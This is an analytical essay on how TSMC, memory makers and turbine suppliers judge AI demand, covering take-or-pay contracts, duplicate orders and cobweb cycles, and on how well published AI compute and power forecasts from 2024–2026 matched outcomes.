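TSMC had idle machines in 2023, although *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) concludes that the boom caught the company unprepared. Its revenue fell by 6.2% in dollar terms in the second quarter of 2023, as customers used up chips they already had. The *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) attributes a fall in gross margin, to 54.1%, mainly to lower factory use and higher electricity costs. Wei said on that call that AI processors for servers made up about 6% of revenue and would reach a low-teens percentage in five years. AI accelerators, a similar category, reached a high-teens percentage in 2025.

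By July 2024, demand was well ahead of supply, but Wei was still asking customers "to be more realistic", according to Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2* (2024). He didn't want to repeat the mistake of 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic and shortages produced demand that didn't last. He hoped the shortage would ease in 2026. But in October 2026, TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, as 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

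When Wei announced a much larger budget in January 2026, he told analysts on TSMC's call that he was still "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a "big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning cloud companies, which showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and found that the companies were "very rich".

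This kind of checking has limits. When Wei asked about electricity, one cloud company told him that it had planned its supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Within a year, data centres across North America were short of power. The answer may have been accurate for that company, but it was a poor guide to the market.

On TSMC's call in July, Wei explained why he discounts customers' forecasts even when he trusts each customer. Every chief executive has to be aggressive, he said, so "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If four cloud companies each sincerely plan to win 40% of the same market, their planned shares total 160%, so at least some of them will need fewer chips than they forecast. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centre buildings and server racks itself, and by October it had sent a team to the United States to look at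 sites and power supplies.

Simple arithmetic helps explain the caution. Suppose a factory costs $4 billion a year for five years, whether or not it runs. If customers fill it, it earns $7 billion a year after other costs, a profit of $3 billion. If it stands empty, the company loses $4 billion a year. To break even on average, the company needs at least a 4/7 (57%) chance of filling it. An investor who thinks an optimistic forecast has a 50% chance of coming true may buy shares in the company, but the company shouldn't build the factory at those odds, because it would lose money on average.

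The chip shortage has so far cost TSMC much less than idle factories would. Its gross margin reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and customers need about five years to switch to another manufacturer. But some will switch if the shortage lasts long enough.

TSMC acted on AI forecasts sooner in packaging than in wafer factories because it had less to lose. It more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024, even as its total capital spending fell slightly. Packaging lines are cheaper than wafer factories and quicker to add, so TSMC only had to trust forecasts for the next year or two.

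### Contracts that commit the buyer

A buyer can make a factory less risky for the supplier by promising to pay for output it may not need. In the example above, if the buyer guarantees $2 billion a year whether or not it takes any chips, the supplier's possible loss falls from $4 billion to $2 billion. The supplier then needs only a 40% chance of filling the factory, instead of 57%.

Memory makers used to have no such protection. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in August that the industry's old "long-term agreements" lasted 12 months and were not binding, as 박 reported in *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*. Most of Micron's new contracts run until the end of 2030. They have no exit clause and are "take-or-pay", meaning a customer who doesn't take the agreed amount must pay anyway.

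Micron has signed 16 such contracts (박, 2026, *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*). Fourteen of them guarantee Micron about $100 billion in total. Customers have also put up $22 billion in prepayments and financial commitments, including $18 billion in cash.

Other memory makers have signed similar deals. The shares in this table come mainly from Han (2026), in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*:

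| Company | Capacity under long-term contract | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | About 70% | Five years, extended by a year every year |
| SK Hynix | About 70% | Usually five years, different for each customer |
| Micron | About 60% | Mostly to the end of 2030, take-or-pay |
| Kioxia | About 50% | Long-term supply agreements |

Samsung's own target is 60–70%. Its total advances from customers rose by 70.4% in the first half of 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*). Under these long-term contracts, buyers and sellers generally renegotiate the price every six or twelve months, often within an agreed range, rather than fixing it for five years.

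Some customers have offered to invest in dedicated production lines for SK Hynix and buy EUV machines for the company. In May, The Korea Times (2026) called these offers unprecedented in the memory industry. SK Hynix already had plenty of cash and was wary. The Standard's *SK Hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* cites two people who said that such deals could tie it to particular buyers and force it to accept lower prices. One source said the company had essentially no spare capacity to sell, whatever the offer.

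Customers often pay a deposit of 20–25% of a gas turbine's price to reserve a slot for one, Scott Strazik of GE Vernova told an investor conference in March. Many haven't yet arranged fuel or a construction company, and some data centre customers haven't chosen a site. A reservation takes 6 to 18 months to become an order. At the end of 2025, data centres accounted for about a third of GE Vernova's 43 GW of reservations but at most 15% of its 40 GW of orders. Its orders will therefore depend much more on AI once customers confirm these reservations.

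A deposit of this size deters a small speculator more than a large AI company. Even if turbines made up half the cost of a $3.5 billion gas plant, a 25% deposit on them would be about $440 million, or 1.5% of the cost of the $30 billion data centre that the plant powers. A company that expects a shortage may be willing to pay that for a turbine it isn't sure it will need.

An order is weaker evidence of demand when the supplier helps finance the customer. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) describes talk in the industry that Samsung and SK Hynix might support AI customers financially. This could protect future orders, but the supplier would still bear much of the loss if the customer failed. Wei said in July that TSMC doesn't make such arrangements.

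Techstrong IT reads TSMC's large budget as a sign that customers have already paid for future capacity. On its calls, TSMC attributes the budget to its own assessment of demand, so the budget alone doesn't show how much customers have committed.

### Orders that overstate demand

A shortage gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose three companies each need 100 chips, and a supplier that can make only 150 divides them in proportion to orders. If all three order 100, each gets 50. If one orders 200, it gets 75 and the others get 37.5 each. The others soon learn to order 200 as well, and each gets 50 again, but the supplier now has orders for 600 chips when its customers need 300. If it builds enough capacity for 600, half will stand idle.

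Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described this problem in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997). It contributed to a loss at Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, which wrote off more than $2 billion of excess stock in 2001. During the internet boom, customers who feared long waits had ordered the same parts from several sellers, then cancelled when demand fell.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many of today's chip orders are duplicates. Take-or-pay contracts should reduce duplication, because a company that signs two of them has to pay for both.

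Duplicate requests are easier to see in the queues for grid connections. A developer who wants one data centre can apply at five sites and build at the first one to get power. Lovins (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that requests to connect large users in Texas rose from 41 GW in early 2024 to 99 GW in February 2025. By August 2026 they had reached 474 GW.

These requests can then raise the official forecast. Lovins notes that Texas counts "prospective" users when it predicts demand, and that in 2025 its grid operator, ERCOT, forecast a 2030 peak of 148 GW, 73% above the 2023 record of 85.5 GW. Developers who read such a forecast have good reason to expect a shortage and to apply at more sites. To break this loop, forecasters have to discount the requests. ERCOT began to do so in 2025, after finding that data centres had used only about half of the power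 they had requested.

Regulators can also make requests for power more expensive. A 2025 Texas law requires large users to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. In Ohio, the utility AEP made large new data centres commit to paying for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Its list of potential projects then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the projects that dropped out may have been real ones that moved to another state, but many developers were evidently unwilling to pay for what they had requested.

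Lovins would require developers to guarantee their payments with bonds or insurance. Insurers would charge more for riskier projects, which would give utilities an outside estimate of how likely each project is to fail. Without a guarantee, other customers could have to pay for power plants and lines that a data centre never uses.

### The cobweb model and memory cycles

Suppliers can build too much even if every order is genuine. In the cobweb model, set out in Mordecai Ezekiel's *The Cobweb Theorem* (1938), producers base their output on today's price, but that output reaches the market one period later. On a graph of supply and demand, the path of prices and quantities looks like a cobweb.

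Suppose buyers will pay a price of 200 minus the amount for sale, so 100 units sell at a price of 100. Producers make 100 units when they expect a price of 100, and 0.8 units more for each point above that:

P_t = 200 − Q_t

Q_{t+1} = 100 + 0.8 · (P_t − 100)

A shortage cuts output to 50, which raises the price to 150. Producers take 150 as their forecast and expand. If a factory takes two years to build, each period lasts two years:

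| Period | Output | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 140 | 60 |
| 2 | 68 | 132 |
| 3 | 126 | 74 |
| 4 | 80 | 120 |

Each swing is 80% as large as the one before, so the market slowly settles. If producers responded by 1.2 units per point instead of 0.8, the swings would grow.

The forecast that the price will stay at 150 is self-defeating, because producers who believe it bring the price down to 60. A forecast of 100 would come true at once. John Muth objected in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961) that producers who understood the market would predict the right price, and the cycle would disappear. But real producers seem to make at least part of the cobweb mistake. Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson found in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015) that shipowners ordered heavily when earnings were high and later earned poor returns. They concluded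 that owners expected high earnings to last longer than they did and underestimated how much their competitors would expand.

Memory makers have often gone through such cycles. They expanded when demand rose, and two or three years later there was too much memory and prices collapsed. In a comparison of the new contracts, 박 gives two examples, the slump after the 2018 boom and the one in 2023, after the pandemic. In 2023, Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won and SK Hynix lost nearly 8 trillion, a total of about $17 billion.

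The model is too simple because it leaves out how long factories last. Farmers can plant less next year, but a memory factory lasts for many years, so a glut can persist until demand catches up. Companies can leave machines idle, but they have already paid for them.

Bank of America expects the new long-term contracts to make memory prices less volatile. The contracts should help suppliers judge demand, and their price floors limit suppliers' losses. But if AI demand fell sharply in 2028, the unneeded factories would still exist, and the contracts would shift more of the cost to customers. Suppliers could still lose money on the 30–50% of capacity outside these contracts, and on any customer that could no longer pay.

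### The 1999 electricity forecast

In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. A well-known version of the claim, by Peter Huber and Mark Mills in *Forbes*, said this would happen within ten years. Lovins presents the coal industry's forecast as a warning for the AI boom, because "hundreds of unneeded power plants" followed.

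The forecast was badly wrong. Mills had estimated that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, but Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab soon checked his assumptions and found that the figure was about eight times too high. Data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023.

The United States also had a power plant boom. Between 2000 and 2005, its generating capacity grew by about 20%, while its electricity use grew by only about 7%. Several of the companies that built the new plants went bankrupt, including NRG and Mirant in 2003 and Calpine in 2005.

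The forecast probably caused little of this. It called for more coal plants, but developers built almost entirely gas plants, roughly 200 GW of them between 2000 and 2004. They had strong reasons to build these regardless of the forecast. Congress had opened wholesale electricity markets to more competitors in 1992, and in 1996 FERC required the owners of transmission lines to carry other companies' power. Efficient gas turbines had become available, gas was cheap, and banks lent readily to independent developers. In June 1998, almost a year before the *Forbes* article, wholesale prices in the Midwest briefly passed $7,000 per megawatt-hour, up from a normal few tens of dollars.

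Britain had a similar rush to build gas plants in the early 1990s, after it privatised its electricity industry. Nobody there was forecasting that the internet would use a large share of the electricity supply.

The American bust also had several causes. Developers built for the same high prices at the same time, as in the cobweb model. Enron's collapse in late 2001 frightened lenders, and higher gas prices later made the new plants more expensive to run. The 1999 claim may have made investors and officials more willing to believe in rapid growth, and Lovins says even top officials accepted it. But deregulation and cheap finance explain the timing and the type of plant much better than the claim does.

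### How to show that a forecast caused an investment

Forecasts and investment usually rise together because both respond to orders. In July 2026, for example, TSMC raised its sales forecast and its capital budget on the same day, after customers had asked for more chips, so we can't conclude that either increase caused the other. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth again, to 44%, but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). By then it had little time left to spend more that year, so we can't infer much from this about how it responds to forecasts in general.

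Expectations changed suddenly in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need far fewer chips. The Kleinman Center's *Load Growth Irrational Exuberance Crashes into DeepSeek* argued that this had destroyed the case for a rush to build gas plants. GE Vernova still signed contracts for 8 GW of gas turbines in the first quarter of 2025, 9 GW in the second, 12 GW in the third and 24 GW in the fourth. Either buyers didn't believe the gloomy forecast, or they expected cheaper AI to increase demand.

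The effect of forecasts is clearest when a rule turns them into purchases, as with PJM's emergency plan to buy power supplies. PJM had based the planned amount on forecasts, so when utilities lowered theirs, observers could trace the effect on the plan without guessing what PJM's managers were thinking.

To measure the effect of forecasts, a researcher needs forecasts that differ for reasons unrelated to demand. Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems used such a case in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (2022). The International Monetary Fund sends a mission chief to each country to prepare its forecasts, and some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others. Because the choice of chief is partly random, Beaudry and Willems could compare the effects of more and less optimistic forecasts. Economies with overly optimistic forecasts tended to contract a few years later, apparently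 because governments and companies had borrowed too much.

A similar study of AI would need, for example, utilities that had hired different consultants by chance and received different forecasts for similar areas. The researcher could compare how many plants and power lines each utility ordered and how many it later used. Board papers would also help if they showed that managers approved a project because of a forecast, before any customer had signed a contract.

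The evidence suggests that published forecasts affect TSMC mostly indirectly. Wei said he relied on customers' private forecasts and his own checks. But the cloud companies also need investors' support, and investors read published forecasts. An optimistic report can therefore help a cloud company raise money and place an order, which TSMC then treats as evidence of demand.

### Today's shortages and yesterday's beliefs

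If TSMC had kept its capital spending at the 2022 level, it would have invested about $12.5 billion more over 2023 and 2024, equal to a fifth of its 2026 budget. On its usual timetable, most of the extra output would have arrived in 2026 and 2027. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that TSMC lacked clean-room space and would be unable to meet demand for another two years. More wafers would have helped less in 2024 and 2025, when packaging and then memory were the main constraints.

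Memory makers had a stronger reason to hold back because they lost money in 2023. They cut investment, and SK Hynix reduced its spending that year by more than half. A factory they postponed in 2023 could have been supplying HBM by now.

The turbine shortage has older causes. After the American gas boom ended, manufacturers had far more capacity than they needed, and GE misjudged the market again when it bought Alstom's power business in 2015. In 2017, GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division, and Siemens announced about 6,900, mostly in its power businesses. Managers who remember those years have asked for deposits before expanding.

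Today's forecasts will affect supply near the end of the decade in the same way. TSMC has declined to say what it will spend after 2026. Analysts' average forecast for 2027 is $75 billion, but Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, as 张 reports. If UBS is right, the $15 billion above the average forecast will add little to chip output before 2029.

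## Published AI forecasts compared with supply limits

Supply limits keep next year's totals from moving much, so a forecaster who models those limits should do well over the first year or two and less well after that. Several AI forecasts from 2024 and 2025 are now old enough to check, but most run to 2028 or 2030, so only their early years have outcomes yet.

### Epoch AI's four ceilings for 2030

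In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). If the trend continued, the largest run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4.

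For each of four inputs, Epoch estimated how much one company could get by 2030 and the largest run that this would allow:

| Limit | Available for one run | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, from linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Up to nine months of consecutive steps | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

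The power estimate starts with US data centres' 2024 capacity of roughly 40 GW. If capacity grew 15% a year, it would reach 90 GW by 2030, and uses other than AI would take 60 GW of that. If the largest company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW, more than the 6 GW that Epoch calculated a run on the trend would need.

Epoch expected chip output to grow by 30–100% a year, about as fast as packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its data estimate includes text, images and video, but not synthetic data.

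Latency limits the size of a training run because a model has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next. If a company trained one model at sites along an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each update would need two trips round the loop. These would take 110 milliseconds at the speed of light in glass, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could read about 10¹⁶ tokens. Epoch calculated that this would be enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the size of the run that the trend projects for 2030, so latency limits only runs well beyond the trend.

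A training run needs all four inputs, so the lowest ceiling limits its size. Power has the lowest ceiling over most of its range, followed by chips. The midpoint of the power range on a logarithmic scale is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is also Epoch's combined estimate. Epoch concluded that the trend could probably continue to 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

Committed capacity covered perhaps the first two or three of the forecast's six years. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and memory makers had already sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory for the same period. Epoch expected TSMC's packaging capacity to be about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, and the planned growth would raise that to 87,000 by the end of 2026. The latest estimates for that date are about 100,000.

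The power estimate has become outdated much faster. The world had about 30 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2026, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI. Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States. If power is divided in the same way, the United States already had more than 20 GW, two-thirds of Epoch's central estimate for 2030.

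Epoch had deliberately assumed that power for data centres would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts predicted. Those predictions then rose steeply. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* adds up American utilities' and grid operators' five-year forecasts of growth in peak demand. The total was 24 GW in 2022, 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025.

Training runs are harder to check because companies rarely publish their size. The largest that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was three times the trend measured from Meta's Llama 3.1 a year earlier. By December 2026 the trend has reached about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4. If nobody has privately trained a larger model, runs have fallen below the trend even though supply would have allowed them to keep up, perhaps because companies moved chips to reinforcement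 learning and to serving customers.

### Forecasts that extend the trend

In 2025, Epoch AI published two more forecasts, which rely more on past growth. One of them, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, predicts that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times as much computing as the largest in 2025. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, two and a half times the earlier estimate but still within that estimate's ranges for power and chips. Epoch looked at each input and found no single compelling reason for growth to stop. It named supply shortages, regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

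It also expected installed computing to grow 2.3-fold a year, and measured growth over roughly the first year was 2.6-fold. Training runs can grow faster than installed capacity for a while because the largest used only about 2.5% of it in 2025. If training computing grows 4.5-fold a year, installed capacity grows 2.3-fold, and runs get 15% longer every year, the largest run's share of capacity grows about 1.7-fold a year and reaches a quarter in early 2030. The 2024 study estimated that one run could use at most about a quarter of American AI capacity, so the trend would reach this limit at about the time the forecast ends.

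The other forecast is *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. It predicts that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, up from a little over 100 MW. The central calculation is

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

The power needed for training runs grows about 2.8-fold a year if computing grows 4.5-fold a year, chips do 40% more work per watt each year and runs last 15% longer each year. In the past, power grew 2.2-fold a year, partly because runs were lengthening faster.

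Epoch and EPRI say that they did not model power supply limits in detail. Only the lower end of their range of 4 to 16 GW for a single training run has much support from committed capacity, since companies had already announced sites of several gigawatts. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's summary has a capacity of about 1.1 GW, and Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. At that pace, a 4 GW site would follow about a year and a half after the 1.1 GW one, and a 16 GW site a little over three years after it. Companies would rarely give a whole site to one training run, so runs of those sizes would probably come later.

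The same paper says worldwide AI capacity could plausibly exceed 100 GW by 2030. If capacity grew 2.2-fold a year from 30 GW at the start of 2026, it would pass 100 GW in mid-2027. The dates differ partly because the paper started from an estimate of only 5 GW for American AI capacity.

### The computing forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how many chips there would be in that scenario. He expected packaging and HBM capacity to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which left growth of about 1.65-fold a year. He also expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year, so total computing would grow about 2.25-fold a year.

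Epoch's measurements allow a direct comparison, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Based on Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | About 6.7 |
| 2025 | 18 | About 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | About 52 |
| 2027 | 100 | Not yet known |

The 2024 figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the total tripled in 2025, and the 2026 figure assumes 2.6-fold growth over the year. Dean's forecast for 2025 was only 10% too low, partly because he started from too high a figure, which offset his underestimate of that year's growth (2.1-fold).

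Comparing growth rates alone would be misleading here. Epoch AI estimates that total computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, nearly 1.5 times Dean's rate. But that period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024, quarterly additions have grown 2.5-fold a year.

TSMC's announced expansion plans covered most of the forecast's 32 months. Dean was less accurate about which component would run short. He thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, but by January 2026 TSMC's chairman was calling them the bottleneck. The total still exceeded the forecast because TSMC and the memory makers expanded faster than Dean expected.

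In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario. It judged growth in computing to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Progress on all the quantitative measures combined was about 65% of the predicted pace. The average rose to 75% when the group counted every prediction separately, and 7 of those 15 predictions were about computing.

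Forecasters have since lowered their estimates for the later years. Europe 2031 reports that the AI Futures Project had expected 435 GW of AI computing by 2030. Europe 2031 itself expects about 370 GW by 2031, mainly because ASML can't make EUV machines fast enough. It expects yearly growth to slow from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold in 2031, which implies about 300 GW in 2030, roughly 30% less than the older forecast. As a check, it estimates that the 700 or so EUV machines in use by 2031 could make chips for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards if they made only AI chips, so half of that output would be enough for the 370 GW forecast.

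### From chip shipments to electricity

Analysts also use shipments to forecast electricity demand. They add up the servers that suppliers expect to ship, subtract those that owners will retire, and multiply:

energy = servers × rated power × average load × overhead × hours

The overhead is the power that the whole building draws divided by the power that its computing equipment draws. Suppose there are 10 million accelerators, each rated at 1.4 kilowatts with its share of a server. They run at 70% of that on average, in buildings with an overhead of 1.2. In a year they use

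10 million × 1.4 kW × 0.7 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours ≈ 103 TWh

or about 2.6% of American electricity. At an average load of 50% they would use 74 TWh. Chip factories limit only the number of servers, so a forecaster can get shipments exactly right and still be far out on electricity.

Dean's forecast for 2025 was close on the number of chips but expected them to need only 15 GW, half of Europe 2031's estimate. The difference comes from the power assumed per chip. Dean allowed 750 watts per H100-equivalent, while Europe 2031's estimate of 30 GW for 20 million H100-equivalents works out to 1,500 watts each.

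The US government's main forecasts come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which builds them from equipment shipments. In December 2024 the lab estimated that data centres had used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7–12% of the country's electricity (Mercom India, *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*). The lab's new edition, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), puts the share at 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5–15.3%.

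This looks like a large increase, but the two forecasts are for different years. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, puts the present share at about 4.5%. If it grows at a steady rate from 2025 to the new range for 2030, it will be between 7% and 9.4% in 2028, within the older range and mostly in its lower half. (The share was already 4.4% in 2023, so 4.5% may well describe an earlier year than 2025. An earlier start would raise the 2028 figures slightly.)

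EPRI now expects 9–17% by 2030, a range 60% higher than its 2024 range, according to Energy Central. EPRI attributes the increase to newly announced data centres and others already under construction.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has by contrast lowered its forecast. In January 2024 it expected data centres and cryptocurrencies worldwide to use about 800 TWh of electricity in 2026, including about 160 TWh for cryptocurrencies. Its April 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, excludes cryptocurrencies and projects that data centres' use will grow from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. At a constant growth rate, they would use about 550 TWh in 2026, about 15% less than the 640 TWh implied by the earlier forecast.

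Planned shipments cover only the first year or two of these forecasts. For later years the forecasters have to guess what companies will order, and they can guess wrong. In 2016 Berkeley Lab expected American data centres to use 73 TWh in 2020, but it later estimated that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018.

### Whether the world could make enough chips

Utilities make their own forecasts, largely from developers' requests for connections, many of which are speculative. *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), by the consultancy London Economics International, tests these forecasts against the supply of chips. The consultancy added up regional forecasts of data centre demand, divided the total by its estimate of the power each AI chip needs, and compared the resulting number of chips with expected world production.

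The consultancy London Economics International examined forecasts of US data center energy demand for 2025 to 2030, in regions that make up 77% of the American power market. It found that meeting these forecasts would require 90% of the world's additional chip supply (*LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported*, 2025). The consultancy considered this unrealistic because the United States accounts for less than half of world demand for chips.

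That figure probably describes chips of every kind. For AI computing, the American share since 2022 is 72%. If the United States kept 72% of new AI chips, it could fill 80% of the data centre demand that London Economics counted. If the regions missing from its count planned data centres at the same rate as the others, total demand would be 117% of world supply, and the United States could fill only 62% of that demand.

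Independent analysts reached a similar result using a different method. They expected about 65 GW of new data centre demand by 2030, 72% of the 90 GW that utilities expected, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*. Utilities also assumed the new data centres would run at an average of 96% of their maximum demand. Experts Epoch consulted in 2024 estimated actual use at 40–50% of rated capacity.

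The Southern Environmental Law Center, which hired the consultants, had an interest in lower forecasts because it opposes new gas plants and pipelines. The basic check is still sound, and it matters because utilities use these forecasts to decide what to build. A regulated utility earns a return on the plants and lines it adds, so it has little reason to question a high forecast.

PJM has since adopted a similar test. Charles River Associates' *PJM Data Center Capacity & Peak Demand Forecast* (2026) starts with unconstrained demand for AI and other computing, then tests it against limits on power, semiconductors, infrastructure and supply chains. A ceiling based on chips limits how far duplicate requests can raise the forecast. But the forecast runs from 2027 to 2047, and today's factories and orders are almost no guide to most of that period.

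### OpenAI's target for 2027

OpenAI forecasts its own data centre capacity and can help make the forecast come true. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI internally expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, capacity has to grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year over the previous two years.

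OpenAI's managers can act on their own figure by signing contracts. As long as they can raise the money, *a* (the share of the gap that people act on) is therefore close to 1 in the formula for sensitivity at each horizon. OpenAI still faces the same lead times as everyone else and rents nearly all of its capacity from other companies.

In May, outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If it does, it would need to only slightly more than double its capacity in 2027 to reach the target. OpenAI also planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The target therefore looks attainable, though a power shortage could easily delay several gigawatts by a few months, into 2028.

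OpenAI could reach 12 GW without taking much from its competitors. If world capacity grew 2.2-fold a year from 30 GW, it would be about 145 GW at the end of 2027, and OpenAI's share would rise from about 6% to 8%. If power supply limited the world to half that growth, 12 GW would be a much larger share, and OpenAI would have to compete harder for sites.

OpenAI would have caused much of its own success, so success would not show that it is good at forecasting. It also has reasons to aim high, since an ambitious plan can impress investors and persuade suppliers to reserve capacity. Dean's forecast is a useful comparison because he was not signing contracts that could help make it come true. In April 2025 he expected the leading AI company to use about 10 GW by December 2027.

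### Errors at short and long horizons

The table below compares forecasts with outcomes. A negative error means that the forecast was too low.

| Quantity | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 chips shipped in 2024 | 4 months | 1.5–2 million | 2.7 million | −25% at best |
| TSMC packaging, wafers a month, end of 2024 | 4 months | 34,000 | 37,500 | −9% |
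| The same, end of 2025 | 16 months | 54,000 | 70,000 | −22% |
| The same, end of 2026 | 28 months | 87,000 | About 100,000 | −13% |
| World AI computing, H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 9 months | 18 million | 20 million | −10% |
| The same, end of 2026 | 21 months | 40 million | About 52 million | −23% |
| Power for AI data centres, end of 2025 | 9 months | 15 GW | About 30 GW | −50% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | 9 months | $18 billion | About $20 billion | −10% |

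The first four rows use figures from Epoch's 2024 study, with TSMC's planned growth for the later years, and the rest come from *AI 2027*. Errors tend to grow with the horizon, as one would expect, but not reliably. The worst miss is at nine months, for power, and comes from a conversion factor. The Nvidia forecast was at least 25% too low with only four months of the year left, probably because nobody outside the company knew how many chips it had already shipped. (The forecast mentioned only the H100, while the outcome includes the similar H200.)

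Forecasts have a mixed record on things that factories don't directly limit. *AI 2027* was as accurate on OpenAI's revenue as on chips. But in a 2025 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%.

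These cases are too few to show that supply limits make forecasts more accurate. Even if four supply-bound forecasts each beat a comparable forecast of another kind, chance alone would produce that result one time in sixteen. The cases are also far from independent, because the forecasters relied on the same announcements from TSMC and every error in the table has the same sign. A sudden fall in demand would have made all the forecasts too high. Several outcomes are also estimates, and Epoch AI says its 90% intervals for individual chips mostly span a factor of about two.

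A fair test would also compare each forecast with a simple extrapolation. Starting from Epoch's 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and assuming growth of 3.3-fold a year gives 22 million for 2025, an error of 10%, the same size as Dean's. For 2026 the extrapolation gives 73 million, which is 40% too high, while Dean's forecast was 23% too low. Dean's attention to packaging and memory made no difference in the first year and seems to have helped in the second. However, the comparison unfairly favors the extrapolation, because it uses a growth rate that nobody knew in full until 2026.
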